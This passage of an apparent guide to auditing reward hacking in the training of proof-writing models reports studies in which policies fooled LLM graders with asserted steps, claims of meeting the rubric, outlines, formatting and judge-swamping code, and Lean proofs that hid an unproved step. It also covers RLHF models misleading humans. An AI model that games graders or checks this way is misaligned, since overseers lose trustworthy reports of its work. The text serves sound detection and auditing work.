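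The evaluator's comments mention the automated scores, so the marking wasn't blind. The evaluator gave full marks to one long geometry proof that used coordinates and wrote that, given its complexity, they would "simply trust the LLM judge", so agreement on that proof is no evidence that Gemini was right.

Gemini and the evaluator disagreed by a large margin on only one proof, for Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO, which Gemini gave a 7 and the evaluator gave a 0. The model wrote it using a procedure that generates many proofs, checks them and revises the best. The proof uses *D* first for a point, then for the constant γ² + Δ², and later treats *D*² as equal to that constant. It also skips a major calculation by calling it straightforward though lengthy, much like the semantic shortcuts in the M2 run.

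Qu and colleagues don't consider this deliberate reward hacking, because other models often tried similar approaches to the problem. The other models' attempts also suggest that this training run may not have created the habit. To find out whether training strengthened it, they would need to compare how often the grader accepted such proofs before and after training. Even a single discrepancy matters, because the evaluator gave only about ten of the trained model's proofs 6 or 7 points. The smaller differences described in the comments also suggest that the grader is too generous. On a problem about polynomials, for example, Gemini gave 6 points and the evaluator gave 4.

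Still, separate evidence suggests that the policy improved. On olympiad problems with known final answers, its success rate rose from 57.5% before reinforcement learning to 67.5% after, although its training had not included such questions. The policy may still have hacked the grader on proofs, but hacking is unlikely to explain all of the progress.

### Can a trained model mislead people too?

People can also become less reliable as a model improves at persuasion. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on rewards meant to reflect human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training did not make the models more accurate, but people accepted their wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems. Expert proof markers usually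 have more time, and the reward in proof training comes from a language model instead of a person. But wording that hides a gap in a proof from the LLM grader may also hide it from an expert.

One proof in Qu and colleagues' audit applied Jensen's inequality, which requires a convex function, to arctanh on the interval from −1 to 1. To show that the second derivative is never negative, the proof gave it as 1/(1 − *x*²), which is always positive on that interval but is actually the first derivative. The true second derivative, 2*x*/(1 − *x*²)², is negative for negative *x*, so the function isn't convex on that interval and the argument fails. An automated verifier apparently missed the error. The evaluator caught it, but a marker who checked only that the stated formula was positive would have accepted the step.

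A proof's style affects how much work it takes to check. The evaluator found the trained model's proofs explicit and easy to follow. Those of another model, Nomos-1, were more concise and sometimes elegant, but this made mistakes harder to detect. An auditor can allow for this by asking markers to recompute each step the proof depends on and to record any they accepted without checking. A proof with unchecked steps then counts as unresolved rather than correct.

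## How are suspicious proofs found and inspected?

A random audit of a few dozen proofs can easily miss a rare trick, so teams also search for proofs with suspicious features and read them closely.

### What flags miss and what they wrongly catch

A flag can come from a program that searches for stock phrases, from statistics on length and layout, or from the scores.

| Flag | What it misses | What it wrongly catches |
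|---|---|---|
| A phrase such as "it can be shown" | Gaps in other words | Routine steps that an author may reasonably skip |
| Unusual length | Short proofs with a gap | Proofs that spell out every case |
| A template that was rare before training | Exploits in ordinary prose | Sound proofs in the same layout |
| A large discrepancy between two graders | Errors that both graders overlook | Correct proofs that the re-grader misjudged |
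| A high score on a problem the policy never solved before | Exploits on problems it sometimes solves | Real progress and lucky successes |

Some of these flags work better for tracking a run than for choosing proofs to read. By the end of the M2 run, most proofs shared one template, so a template flag would have picked out nearly every proof. A length flag would have missed the coin proof, which was short for that run.

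When a policy suddenly earns full marks on a hard problem that it failed in all 16 attempts before training, the new proofs are worth reading early, because a policy that can't solve a problem can earn full marks on it only through a grading error. But 16 failures don't show that the policy couldn't solve the problem, since its true success rate before training could still have been as high as 17% (the 95% upper limit).

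Before using a phrase rule, a team should run it on proofs it already trusts. Lyu and colleagues tested their detectors of degenerate answers this way. The detectors flagged none of 12,500 reference solutions and matched all 6,123 labels in a collection of known exploits. They are this precise because they flag a response only if the degenerate pattern dominates it and it contains no real mathematical work. In proofs, the exploit is usually surrounded by real mathematical work, so a usable rule has to be looser and will flag more legitimate text. If a rule flags a fifth of the trusted proofs, the phrase is probably normal mathematical style.

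Flags have the same base-rate problem as graders. When exploits are rare, even a fairly good rule will mostly flag proofs that don't contain one. Suppose 2% of high-scoring proofs contain an exploit, and a rule flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 high-scoring proofs, it flags 16 with exploits and 49 without, so about three-quarters of the flagged proofs are not exploits. A flag is therefore a reason to read a proof, but not enough to conclude that it contains an exploit.

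### Finding when a pattern began

A flagged phrase is stronger evidence of reward hacking if it was rare before training and then spread among high-scoring proofs. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests how well automated detectors can identify when such a change begins. The researchers trained a small model on medical questions and instruction-following tasks, and added a bonus to the judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as certain words, self-praise or a three-part layout. This let them track the score with and without the bonus. Hacking appeared in six of their eight runs.

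They dated its start to the first step at which two measures had each passed its threshold: the average gap between the two scores, and the share of top-scoring responses with the rewarded feature. In one run, 12 combinations of thresholds gave starting points between steps 91 and 95. In another, where the three-part layout spread gradually, the starting points ranged from step 301 to step 443, so an exact starting step would have meant little.

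The detectors saw the tasks, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the bonus. The best detector was a language-model agent that compared checkpoints and ran its own statistics. Its errors totaled 120 steps over the six runs, 82 of them in the gradual run. A general coding agent raised the alarm 302 steps early in one run because responses were getting longer. Simpler monitors, which judged a few responses from each checkpoint separately, raised no alarm in three of the six runs, and showing them the scores didn't help.

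The researchers suggest that human auditors measure a suspected pattern at widely spaced checkpoints, then read more checkpoints around the point where it rises. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints isn't enough, since an agent that did this in a trial run noticed the exploit but dated it to step 631 instead of step 116.

People can recognise these patterns fairly consistently. Five of the paper's authors labelled 120 responses without knowing which stage of training they came from, and any two of them agreed on whether the pattern was absent, weak or dominant 85% of the time. But they had been told which pattern to look for. The planted features also leave visible traces in the text, as the researchers acknowledge, while a false lemma in ordinary prose may not.

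### Answers that claimed to satisfy the rubric

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combined phrase flags with re-grading on a larger scale. Its tasks were science questions marked against rubrics, not olympiad proofs, but some asked for derivations. The training grader, the language model Qwen3-32B, decided which rubric items each response met.

The researchers compared two ways of preparing a policy for reinforcement learning. In one, the policy imitated complete answers by a larger teacher model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximise the score. In the other, on-policy distillation (OPD), the policy wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Both policies were then trained against the same grader.

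The policy that had started by imitating answers increasingly claimed to have done the work instead of doing it. One question asked for a derivation of a Boltzmann distribution (the probability of each state of a physical system) under a constraint on how close particles can be. The policy described a derivation without giving one, claimed that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader gave this answer full marks, but gave 0.648 to the other policy's answer, which included formulas.

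Wang and colleagues searched responses from step 600 for claims that they were correct or met the rubric. The search flagged 3,082 of the imitation run's 4,096 responses. Qwen3-32B then regraded the flagged responses under instructions to ignore such claims and to quote supporting text for every content requirement it considered met. A final check removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or only asked for an answer. Unflagged responses kept their original scores.

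| | Imitation, then RL | OPD, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Responses flagged | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Mean score from the training grader | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Mean after re-grading | 0.422 | not stated |
| Mean after the check of quotations | 0.404 | 0.889 |

In the imitation run, re-grading accounts for about 96% of the total drop, and the check of quotations accounts for the rest. Qwen3-32B was both the training grader and the re-grader, and it could often tell that content was missing once the prompt told it to look, so the original mistakes can't all have come from a lack of ability. Because both graders were the same model, the re-grading may also miss other flaws that the training grader missed.

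The OPD run's steady score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the procedure re-graded only 1.7% of its responses. Judging by the published averages, those responses lost roughly 0.3 points each, compared with 0.57 for the flagged responses in the imitation run. Grading a random sample of unflagged responses with the same strict prompt would have shown what the phrase search missed.

Wang and colleagues did apply a strict prompt to every response in a separate comparison on held-out questions, with GPT-4o-mini as grader. The OPD policies still scored higher, but only by 0.735 to 0.682 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.829 to 0.815 for a 7-billion-parameter model. The grader and the responses were different, so these figures don't contradict the table, but they are a reason for some caution about the size of the gap.

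In 41.2% of the flagged run's groups, all eight responses to a question got full marks on the rubric, so even an honest derivation in such a group would have earned no more than the other responses.

In another run, the teacher wrote its answers without the instruction to maximise the score, and the policy learned a different exploit, which was to write outlines of answers. Its response to a question about why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation included the instruction "provide a quantitative example" but no example, and the grader gave it full marks. Wang and colleagues needed a new rule to detect these outlines, which flagged responses with at least five bullet points beginning with words such as "Discuss" or "Provide". The rule flagged 42.6% of responses late in the run, and re-grading lowered the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362. They note that the rule also flags legitimate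 step-by-step advice.

To avoid penalizing style, their prompt tells GPT-4o-mini not to count headings, long explanations or ordinary mistakes as exploits, and not to disregard real content because the response boasts about its correctness elsewhere. A script also checks that each quotation appears word for word in the response. For proofs, though, a match shows only that the claim is in the text, so a false lemma would pass this check.

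### An exploit found by accident

Sometimes the first warning is a score that rises too fast. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs that tested different mixtures of rewards. In one, GPT-4o judged the model's answers to factual questions against known answers. After about 400 steps, the share GPT-4o judged correct on SimpleQA, a set of questions outside the training data, jumped from about 5% to about 95%. The other 15 runs looked normal.

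Su first checked whether the answers were right. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the model's answers, but only 6.7% contained the known answer or its main words. Su doesn't explain why the acceptance rate is so much lower on this sample than on the training curve. GPT-4o then graded the same answers five times, and its acceptance rate stayed between 32% and 34%, so the high score was not due to chance variation in grading.

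The next step was to count stylistic features. On questions of the kind used in training, 59% of the model's answers had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section. To test whether style affected the verdicts, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to answers from several models without changing their content, then ran the judge on them again. The untrained model's acceptance rate on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The judge was therefore biased toward this formatting before training, and one policy had learned to use that bias.

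Su argues that the exploiting model gained little from reformatting because it had already found the style the judge was most likely to accept. The evidence is mixed. After reformatting, the model's acceptance rate fell from 50.7% to 46.7% on the type of question it was trained on, but rose from 31.3% to 41.3% on SimpleQA, almost as large a gain as the untrained model's. The evidence is clearer when a stronger model does the reformatting, since the untrained model then gained 14.7 points on SimpleQA while the exploiting model lost 1.3. The reformatter may also have corrected some answers, and Su doesn't report how many contained the known answer afterwards. Removing the formatting from the exploiting model's answers would have been a more direct test.

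### Reading a flagged proof

The following example is invented. The task is to prove that the product of four consecutive positive integers is never a perfect square, and the policy writes:

> We are given four consecutive positive integers *n*, *n* + 1, *n* + 2 and *n* + 3.
>
> **Step 1.** Suppose their product is a perfect square.
>
> **Step 2.** It can be shown that no two of the four numbers share a prime factor.
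>
> **Step 3.** Each of the four numbers must therefore be a perfect square.
>
> **Step 4.** Two consecutive positive integers cannot both be perfect squares, so we have a contradiction.
>
> **Verification.** For *n* = 1 the product is 24, and for *n* = 2 it is 120. Neither is a square.
>
> This proof is complete and fully rigorous.

Suppose the training grader gives this proof 7 out of 7. A strong grader would probably catch the error, but the example is short enough to show the whole procedure.

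1. **Check that the proof answers the stated problem.** An and colleagues found that models sometimes change a quantifier, add an assumption, weaken the conclusion or prove only a special case, and then present the result as the original theorem. The inspector should compare the problem with the proof's assumptions and its last line. Here they match, since the argument is meant to cover every positive *n*.
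2. **List the load-bearing steps.** These are the steps without which the conclusion does not follow, and the easiest way to find them is to work backwards. The contradiction in step 4 needs step 3, and step 3 needs step 2. The verification section supports nothing, because two examples can't establish a claim about all integers.
3. **Ask whether each of these steps is derived, cited or only asserted.** Step 3 uses a standard fact: if numbers with no common prime factors multiply to a square, each is a square. Step 4 is easy to check, since consecutive positive squares differ by at least 3. Step 2 is only asserted.
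4. **Test the claims on small cases.** For *n* = 1 the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and both 2 and 4 are even. Step 2 is false. In fact it fails for every *n*, because four consecutive integers always include two even ones. If the claim had survived a few cases, it would still have needed a proof.
5. **Look for text addressed to the grader.** The last sentence adds no mathematics. It wouldn't make a valid proof wrong, but it gives the inspector something to search for in other proofs.

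Most of the difficult judgments are about skipped steps. Under the rules for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of model-written proofs, human judges failed a proof if it called a step trivial when the reason wasn't immediately obvious, left out heavy algebra, generalised from a pattern without proof, or cited a theorem that an online search couldn't find. They allowed small slips, such as an easily fixed calculation error. The models were told not to skip steps, so the judges treated a missing step as a sign that the model couldn't supply it. That inference is less fair to a policy that hasn't been given this instruction.

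Long passages that serve no mathematical purpose make a proof suspicious, even if they don't boast about it, because they may be aimed at the grader. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned during reinforcement learning to put increasingly complex code in its output. The code overwhelmed the language-model judge, which then accepted wrong results.

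### Rewriting the proof and deleting a step

Reading the invented proof shows that it is wrong, but not why the grader accepted it. Two tests can help. The first changes the presentation but keeps the argument, which should leave the score about the same. The second removes part of the argument, which should lower the score if the proof had earned it. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) applies the same principle to language-model judges in general. It changes the layout, wording or length of a response to check that the score stays the same, and reverses the response's meaning to check that the verdict reverses too.

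For the rewriting test, someone removes the template and the boast but keeps every mathematical claim:

> Suppose *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)(*n* + 3) is a perfect square for some positive integer *n*. No two of the four factors share a prime factor, so each factor is a perfect square. But two consecutive positive integers cannot both be perfect squares, a contradiction.

The rewritten proof has to keep the false claim. If a language model does the rewriting, a person should compare the steps the proof depends on in both versions, because the model may correct the claim or supply a missing reason without flagging the change. For M3, Chen and colleagues included a similar rewrite in the reward computation, where a model removes fixed openings and headings before the judges see a proof.

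For the deletion test, someone removes step 2 from the original proof, which leaves step 3 with no support for its claim that all four numbers are squares. The training grader then marks each version with its usual prompt and rubric. The scores below are invented too.

| Original | Plain rewrite | Step 2 deleted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 7 | The presentation earned the marks |
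| 7 | 7 | 2 | The grader required the step but didn't check that it was true |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | The grader, or its rubric, doesn't require the step |

In the last case, the rubric may be at fault. Ma and colleagues had experts review model-written rubrics, and the experts' most serious complaint was that many rubrics awarded points merely for stating a lemma, definition or formula.

The deletion test should also include a correct proof, to show whether the grader can notice a missing step. For this problem, multiplying the outer and inner pairs gives (*n*² + 3*n*)(*n*² + 3*n* + 2), which equals (*n*² + 3*n* + 1)² − 1. No positive square is one less than another square, so the product isn't a square. Deleting the calculation and its result leaves only the remark about squares, so the score should fall sharply.

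A subtler version removes the reason for a step but leaves its claim. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) uses this method to test programs that translate proofs into Lean. A language model splits each proof into steps with a reason and an outcome, and a reason can be deleted only if the outcome still reads as a complete claim without it. In a test of graders, this would imitate the M2 policy's semantic shortcuts. But the missing reason has to be substantial. If the correct proof above stated its identity without the calculation, a grader could reasonably give it full marks, since anyone can check the identity by multiplying out.

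A grader can hold up against changes in style and still miss errors in logic. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) tested models that score mathematical reasoning step by step. Changes in style moved the scores by less than 0.1, but the models were inconsistent at detecting corrupted logic. A team that tested these graders only by rewriting the reasoning in a plain style would have missed this weakness.

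Both tests need repeated grading. If a grader's marks for the same proof vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and it marks each version eight times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.5 points. A drop of less than about one point on a single proof could easily be noise.

A lower score after rewriting one proof also doesn't show that training taught the policy anything, because a grader can favour formatting from the start, as Su's judge did. A team can again compare early and late proofs with the same training score, this time by rewriting both and measuring the average drop in score. Suppose the early proofs drop by 0.5 points and the late ones by 2. Then the grader already gave about half a point for presentation before training, and the policy has since learned to gain another 1.5.

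## How is an exploit told from a valid but unusual proof?

Some proofs that an audit flags are correct. A proof that works through every case by hand, or uses two pages of algebra to prove a geometry theorem, looks padded, and an inspector who has just read a dozen exploits may mistake it for another.

The test is whether the proof is valid by ordinary mathematical standards. A proof is valid if it ends with the statement the problem asks for, and if every step the conclusion depends on follows from the problem's assumptions, from earlier steps, or from an established theorem whose conditions hold. It doesn't have to resemble the reference solution, or be elegant or short. If the training grader gave full marks to a valid proof, the grade was correct.

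This criterion, read literally, would fail a lot of good mathematics, because written proofs contain slips. Chen and colleagues print in full a proof by MiniMax-M3 that helps to show how to tell a slip from an exploit. The proof answers Problem 1 of the 2025 IMO, which calls a line sunny if it is not parallel to the *x*-axis, the *y*-axis or the line *x* + *y* = 0. The problem asks how many of *n* lines can be sunny if together they pass through every point (*a*, *b*) with positive whole-number coordinates and *a* + *b* ≤ *n* + 1.

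M3 treated *n* = 3, which has six points, as a separate case. It wrote that any three collinear points among them lie on *x* + *y* = 4. This is false, since (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3) all lie on *x* = 1. M3 then concluded that a sunny line contains at most two of the six points, which is true because no line through three of them is sunny. It also overlooked that the one non-sunny line might miss all six points. In that case the two sunny lines would have to cover all six, but they can cover at most four.

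In Chen and colleagues' expert review, this proof received 7 out of 7 as complete and correct. That seems fair, because a reader can repair both flaws by looking at a sketch of six points. A gap is serious when filling it requires an idea or a calculation that the problem was meant to test.

### Valid proofs that look suspicious

A geometry proof that uses coordinates can be valid, but it often looks suspicious because pages of formulas can hide a missing argument. The evaluator who reviewed QED-Nano's proofs named a strong preference for heavy computation in geometry as the model's main stylistic weakness, which doesn't make a proof invalid. Qu and colleagues think most language models share this habit, and that it probably reflects what current reinforcement learning rewards.

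Whether a proof is valid depends little on its method, as Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO shows. The human evaluator failed QED-Nano's computational proof, partly because of an algebraic error. M3 also used coordinates, and Chen and colleagues' reviewers upheld its score of 7 out of 7.

The problem starts with two circles that meet at *A* and *B*. The line through their centres meets the circles at *C* and *D*, and *P* is the centre of the circle through *A*, *C* and *D*. M3 put one centre at the origin and the other on the *x*-axis, then derived a formula for each point in turn. Such formulas are tedious to derive but easy to test with numbers. Suppose the centres are 14 apart and the radii are 13 and 15. Then *A* is (5, 12), *C* is (−13, 0) and *D* is (29, 0). M3's formulas put *P* at (8, −12), which is the same distance from *A*, *C* and *D*, as the centre must be, since the squared distance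 to each is 585. Testing one set of numbers doesn't prove a formula, but it catches most slips, so a marker who tests every formula this way doesn't have to rely on another grader's judgement of a long calculation.

Reviewers also dislike exhaustive casework. On Problems 1, 4 and 5 of the same contest, they found M3's proofs fully correct but dependent on long case analysis that never reached the essential structure of the problem. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reward. Because only the lowest of three marks counted, the policy learned to argue in whatever way was hardest to fault. This is their interpretation, not an experimental result, but if it is right, training shaped M3's style to suit its graders, much as it did in the M2 run. It still wouldn't be reward hacking, because a proof that correctly handles every case is valid. An inspector should check whether the list of cases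 is complete, which is where the sunny-line proof went wrong.

A policy may also cite a theorem that is little known or far above the level of the contest. The Russian problem discussed below was set for ninth-graders, and the M2 policy tried to solve it with Pell's equation, a topic in number theory that few of them would know. The inspector has to find the theorem's exact statement and check that its conditions hold. The theorem may turn out to be the problem itself under another name. Quoting it is still a valid argument, but whether that deserves full marks depends on the rubric.

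A grader can also reject a correct solution because it is brief. Qu and colleagues ran QED-Nano with the DeepSeekMath-V2 search procedure, in which the model checks its own solutions against strict standards of rigour and revises those that fall short. On problems with known final answers, its accuracy fell from 66.3% to 58.3%. They explain that the procedure rejected correct solutions for skipping details and replaced them with ones that looked more rigorous but could be less accurate. The effect depends on the model, since the same procedure raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.8%.

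The hardest case for a grader with a rubric is a valid proof that uses a method the rubric doesn't mention. Qu and colleagues compared five grading prompts on 438 human-graded solutions. The most accurate was a strict version of Ma and colleagues' prompt, with an average error of 1.21 points, compared with 1.43 for the version in which the rubric is advisory. Qu and colleagues describe the strict prompt as rejecting solutions that deviate from the rubric, but it includes an instruction to match the steps of a different valid method to the rubric steps that play the same role and award the same points.

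A grader's average error can hide large errors on valid but unusual proofs. If 2% of all proofs are of this kind and the grader gives each of them 2 points instead of 7, the average error rises by only about 0.1 points, less than half of the strict prompt's overall improvement. A team therefore has to test its grader separately on a set of valid but unusual proofs.

A model can also favour a worse proof because of its appearance. For Problem 2 of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, M3's search produced one proof worth 6 points, but in the final round, where the model compares proofs in pairs, it chose one worth 2 points for its style.

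### What two verdicts can mean

When a training grader and a re-grader both judge a proof, there are four possible results. The table assumes that the training grader accepts 90% of valid proofs and the stricter re-grader accepts 80%. It also assumes that each accepts 10% of invalid proofs and that their errors are independent. The last two columns give the share of proofs in each row that are valid if 50% or 5% of all the policy's proofs are valid.

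| Training grader | Re-grader | Possible explanations | Valid, policy right 50% | Valid, policy right 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | Valid proof; blind spot that both graders share | 99% | 79% |
| Accepts | Rejects | Exploit; ordinary grading error; unusual valid proof that the re-grader misjudged | 67% | 10% |
| Rejects | Accepts | Unusual valid proof that the rubric doesn't cover; lenient re-grader | 47% | 4% |
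| Rejects | Rejects | Invalid proof; valid proof that contradicts a faulty reference solution or rubric | 2% | 0.1% |

Auditors look for exploits in the second row. If the policy is right half the time, two-thirds of the proofs in that row are valid, because a strict re-grader rejects so many correct ones. On problems the policy rarely solves, nine in ten are invalid. A team that treats every disagreement in that row as an exploit will therefore be mostly right only on hard problems.

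An audit of high-scoring proofs never sees the last two rows, so it misses valid proofs that training is teaching the policy to avoid.

Real graders' errors are not independent, so the first and last rows are less trustworthy than they look. Invalid proofs end up in the first row when both graders miss the same error, and valid proofs end up in the last when both graders use the same faulty reference solution. Public collections do contain faulty reference proofs. When Qu and colleagues assembled their training problems from such collections, they had a language model screen out reference proofs with substantial gaps.

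### The unlucky numbers

Verdicts alone don't explain why two gradings of a proof disagree. The re-grader's written objections do if they are correct, but they are incorrect in Chen and colleagues' example of a semantic shortcut from the M2 run.

The problem comes from the ninth-grade paper of the 2010 All-Russian Olympiad. It calls a positive integer *n* unlucky if no integers *x* and *y* greater than 1 satisfy

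*n* = (*x*² − 1) / (*y*² − 1).

Chen and colleagues' shortened version of the problem asks for all unlucky numbers. The original, which Art of Problem Solving's *2010 All-Russian Olympiad* (2019) gives in English, asks only whether there are finitely or infinitely many. The policy's boxed answer, "infinitely many", fits the original question and matches the official solution on olimpiada.ru.

The training grader gave the proof 1.0 and the re-grader gave it 0.1. The policy attempted a complete classification on the way to its answer, and all but one of its claims are true.

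| Policy's claim | True? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No non-square is unlucky | Yes | Solutions come from Pell's equation |
| 4 is unlucky | Yes | (2*y* − *x*)(2*y* + *x*) = 3 forces *y* = 1 |
| No even square *m*² from 16 up is unlucky | Yes | Take *y* = *m*/2 and *x* = *m*²/2 − 1 |
| Every odd square from 9 up is unlucky | No | 225 = (26² − 1) / (2² − 1) |
| There are infinitely many unlucky numbers | Yes | The square of every odd prime is unlucky |

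The re-grader's first objection concerns the non-squares. The policy had said that one can multiply a solution of Pell's equation by the trivial solution (1, 1) to get new ones, but didn't carry this out. The calculation is short. For any non-square *n*, a classical theorem provides positive integers *u* and *v* with *u*² − *nv*² = 1. Take *x* = *u* + *nv* and *y* = *u* + *v*. Expanding the squares gives

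*x*² − *ny*² = (1 − *n*)(*u*² − *nv*²) = 1 − *n*,

which rearranges to *x*² − 1 = *n*(*y*² − 1). Both *x* and *y* exceed 1, so *n* is not unlucky. For example, *n* = 2 has the solution *u* = 3, *v* = 2, which gives *x* = 7 and *y* = 5, and 48/24 is indeed 2. The policy's step was sketchy but sound. It also isn't load-bearing for the original question, since showing that some numbers are not unlucky can't show that infinitely many are.

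The second objection concerns the odd squares. The re-grader was right that the policy's proof claimed a contradiction without deriving one. But the re-grader's counterexample, 9 = (5² − 1)/(2² − 1), is wrong, because the quotient is 24/3 = 8.

The policy's answer that 9 is unlucky is correct. If 9 could be expressed in this form, then 9*y*² − *x*² = 8, or (3*y* − *x*)(3*y* + *x*) = 8. The two factors add up to 6*y*. Two positive integers with product 8 are either 1 and 8, which add up to 9, or 2 and 4, which add up to 6. Only 6 is a multiple of 6, and it gives *y* = 1, which the problem excludes.

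The re-grader concluded that one elementary computation refutes the boxed answer, but the answer is correct. Chen and colleagues repeat the mistake in their discussion when they write that a judge would reject the answer at once after checking whether the policy's set contains 9.

The true counterexample to the policy's claim is 225, which is both 15² and (26² − 1)/3. The argument fails where the policy wrote that if the number is *m*², then *x* must leave a remainder of 1 or −1 on division by *m*. The equation only implies that *x*² leaves a remainder of 1. The two conditions are equivalent if *m* is an odd prime, but not if *m* is 15, since 26 leaves a remainder of 11 and 11² = 121 leaves a remainder of 1.

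The squares of odd primes were enough for the policy's proof, because there are infinitely many of them. Suppose *x*² − 1 = *p*²(*y*² − 1) for an odd prime *p*, with *x* and *y* greater than 1.

1. *p*² divides (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1). These factors differ by 2, so *p* can't divide both, and *p*² must divide one of them. As *x* is greater than 1, it is at least *p*² − 1.
2. The equation also gives (*py* − *x*)(*py* + *x*) = *p*² − 1. Both factors are positive integers, so *py* + *x* is at most *p*² − 1.
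3. Then *x* is less than *p*² − 1, which contradicts the first step.

Another valid answer uses only the prime 3. The same argument works with any power of 3 in place of *p*, so 9, 81, 729 and so on are all unlucky, which is enough for the proof. If a rubric gave two points for considering the squares of primes, a grader would have to recognise that the powers of 3 serve the same purpose.

A low mark for the policy's proof is still defensible. The whole difficulty of the original question is proving that some infinite family is unlucky, and the policy only wrote that simplifying "leads to contradictions". A lenient marker might give it some credit for looking among the odd squares.

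But the re-grader's published diagnosis is wrong. The proof's final answer was right, and the training grader's mistake was to overlook a false claim that had no argument behind it. The re-grader's diagnosis was that the training grader had accepted a wrong final answer. A team that believed this might add a check of final answers to its grader, which wouldn't have caught this proof.

Counting the coin problem, two of the four published refutations rest on false arithmetic. Both proofs deserved to fail anyway. But a re-grader that produces false counterexamples can also produce one against an unusual valid proof, and it would look just as decisive. It is safer to treat such a rejection as unresolved until someone finds a valid reason for it.

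### Ways to settle a dispute

The simplest way to tell an exploit from a valid but unusual proof is to write out in full the step that the graders disagree about. For the non-squares, this took two lines and showed that the policy had only been brief. It would have exposed the false remainder claim in the case of the odd squares.

M3's search contains similar cases. On Problem 1 of the 2025 IMO, revisions that expanded a hand-waved induction step raised its best proof from 5 points to 7. On Problem 3 of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, one judge gave the best proof 7 and another gave it 6, judging one step under-justified. Since the system keeps the lowest mark, the proof stayed at 6 through all ten rounds of revision. A person could presumably have settled the disagreement by writing out that step.

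An expanded proof is a new proof, though, so its mark doesn't automatically carry over to the original. If the expansion adds only routine steps, the original was just terse. But if it needs an idea that the policy never mentioned, the original had a real gap, even though the claim is true. Whoever expands the proof should therefore note what they had to add.

If the claim is in doubt, searching for a counterexample may be quicker. It helps to first work out how far to search. For an odd square *m*², the factors *my* − *x* and *my* + *x* have product *m*² − 1 and sum 2*my*. Two positive integers with that product add up to at most *m*², so *y* is at most *m*/2. A short program can therefore decide for certain whether a given odd square is unlucky.

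This problem shows that testing small cases can mislead. The first six odd squares above 1 (9, 25, 49, 81, 121 and 169) are all unlucky, and the policy's claim first fails at the seventh. Someone who stopped after six would have been fairly confident in a false claim. A counterexample settles the question, but only after someone has redone the arithmetic. Redoing it for the re-grader's supposed counterexample, 9, takes a few seconds.

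Some disputes need a specialist, particularly those about a cited theorem or about what authors in a field may leave out. In the earlier example of the positive semidefinite matrix, the graders differed over an unstated convention, which a specialist could identify but no calculation could have resolved. The specialist should see the step and both objections without being told which grader raised which. If specialists also disagree, the problem statement is probably ambiguous, and the proof shouldn't count as an exploit.

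### Formal proof and its limits

A team can also translate the disputed claim into a formal language such as Lean and have the proof assistant check it. Formalizing one step usually takes much less work than formalizing the whole proof. The identity behind the Pell step, for instance, is a routine algebraic check in Lean.

A formal proof of a step shows that the step is true, but not that the policy justified it, since the translator may have filled the gap. Failure to produce a formal proof shows even less, because the translator may have lacked a suitable library or stopped trying.

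The formal statement may also differ from the original, as can easily happen with the Russian problem. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 7/2 is 3. Copying the fraction (*x*² − 1)/(*y*² − 1) into Lean using natural numbers would therefore change the problem without any warning. With *x* = 12 and *y* = 4, the fraction is 143/15, or about 9.5, which Lean rounds down to 9, so 9 would no longer be unlucky. In fact, no number would be, because for every *n*, if *y* is large enough, some *x* gives a quotient that rounds down to *n*. Lean would then certify a proof that there are no unlucky numbers, when there are infinitely many. The safe translation avoids division and states the condition as *x*² − 1 = *n*(*y*² − 1).

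Even when the statement is right, the checking software around Lean can let a bad proof through. Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, audited Lean proofs by three language models. Lean's placeholder "sorry" stands in for a missing proof and allows an unfinished file to compile, so evaluation software usually rejects any file in which it detects "sorry". Some proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B compiled and passed this check although Lean had never verified one of their steps, because they used a search command that could leave the step unproved without producing an explicit "sorry". The theorem then depended on sorryAx, the axiom behind the placeholder, which asserts whatever is missing.

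The developers of DeepSeek-Prover had already reported this loophole in an earlier version of Lean, and Bodla and Yang found that it still worked in the version they used. The table shows its effect on PutnamBench, a collection of 659 formal competition problems. The model made independent attempts in the first two rows, while a search procedure guided it in the last two.

| Attempts per problem | Apparently solved | Relied on the hidden axiom | Left after the audit |
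|---|---|---|---|
| 32, independent | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| 128, independent | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| 32, guided search | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| 128, guided search | 44 | 19 | 25 |

With 128 attempts per problem, more than 40% of DeepSeek-Prover's apparent solutions on one benchmark were not proofs. The other two models produced none of these false proofs, and DeepSeek-Prover produced none that passed on the other three benchmarks. Bodla and Yang did not train the models further, so the results show a flaw in the checking but don't show that reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit it.

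Bodla and Yang's method also shows how to treat unusual proofs fairly. The known exploits combined the search command with lemmas about cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets and look out of place in many competition problems. Bodla and Yang used these features only to select proofs for closer inspection. They counted a proof as a potential exploit only if Lean's report of the axioms behind the theorem included sorryAx. They requested this report for every proof that compiled, including ordinary-looking ones. When a proof contained one of the suspicious constructions, they also removed the construction and confirmed that the rest of the proof no longer compiled.

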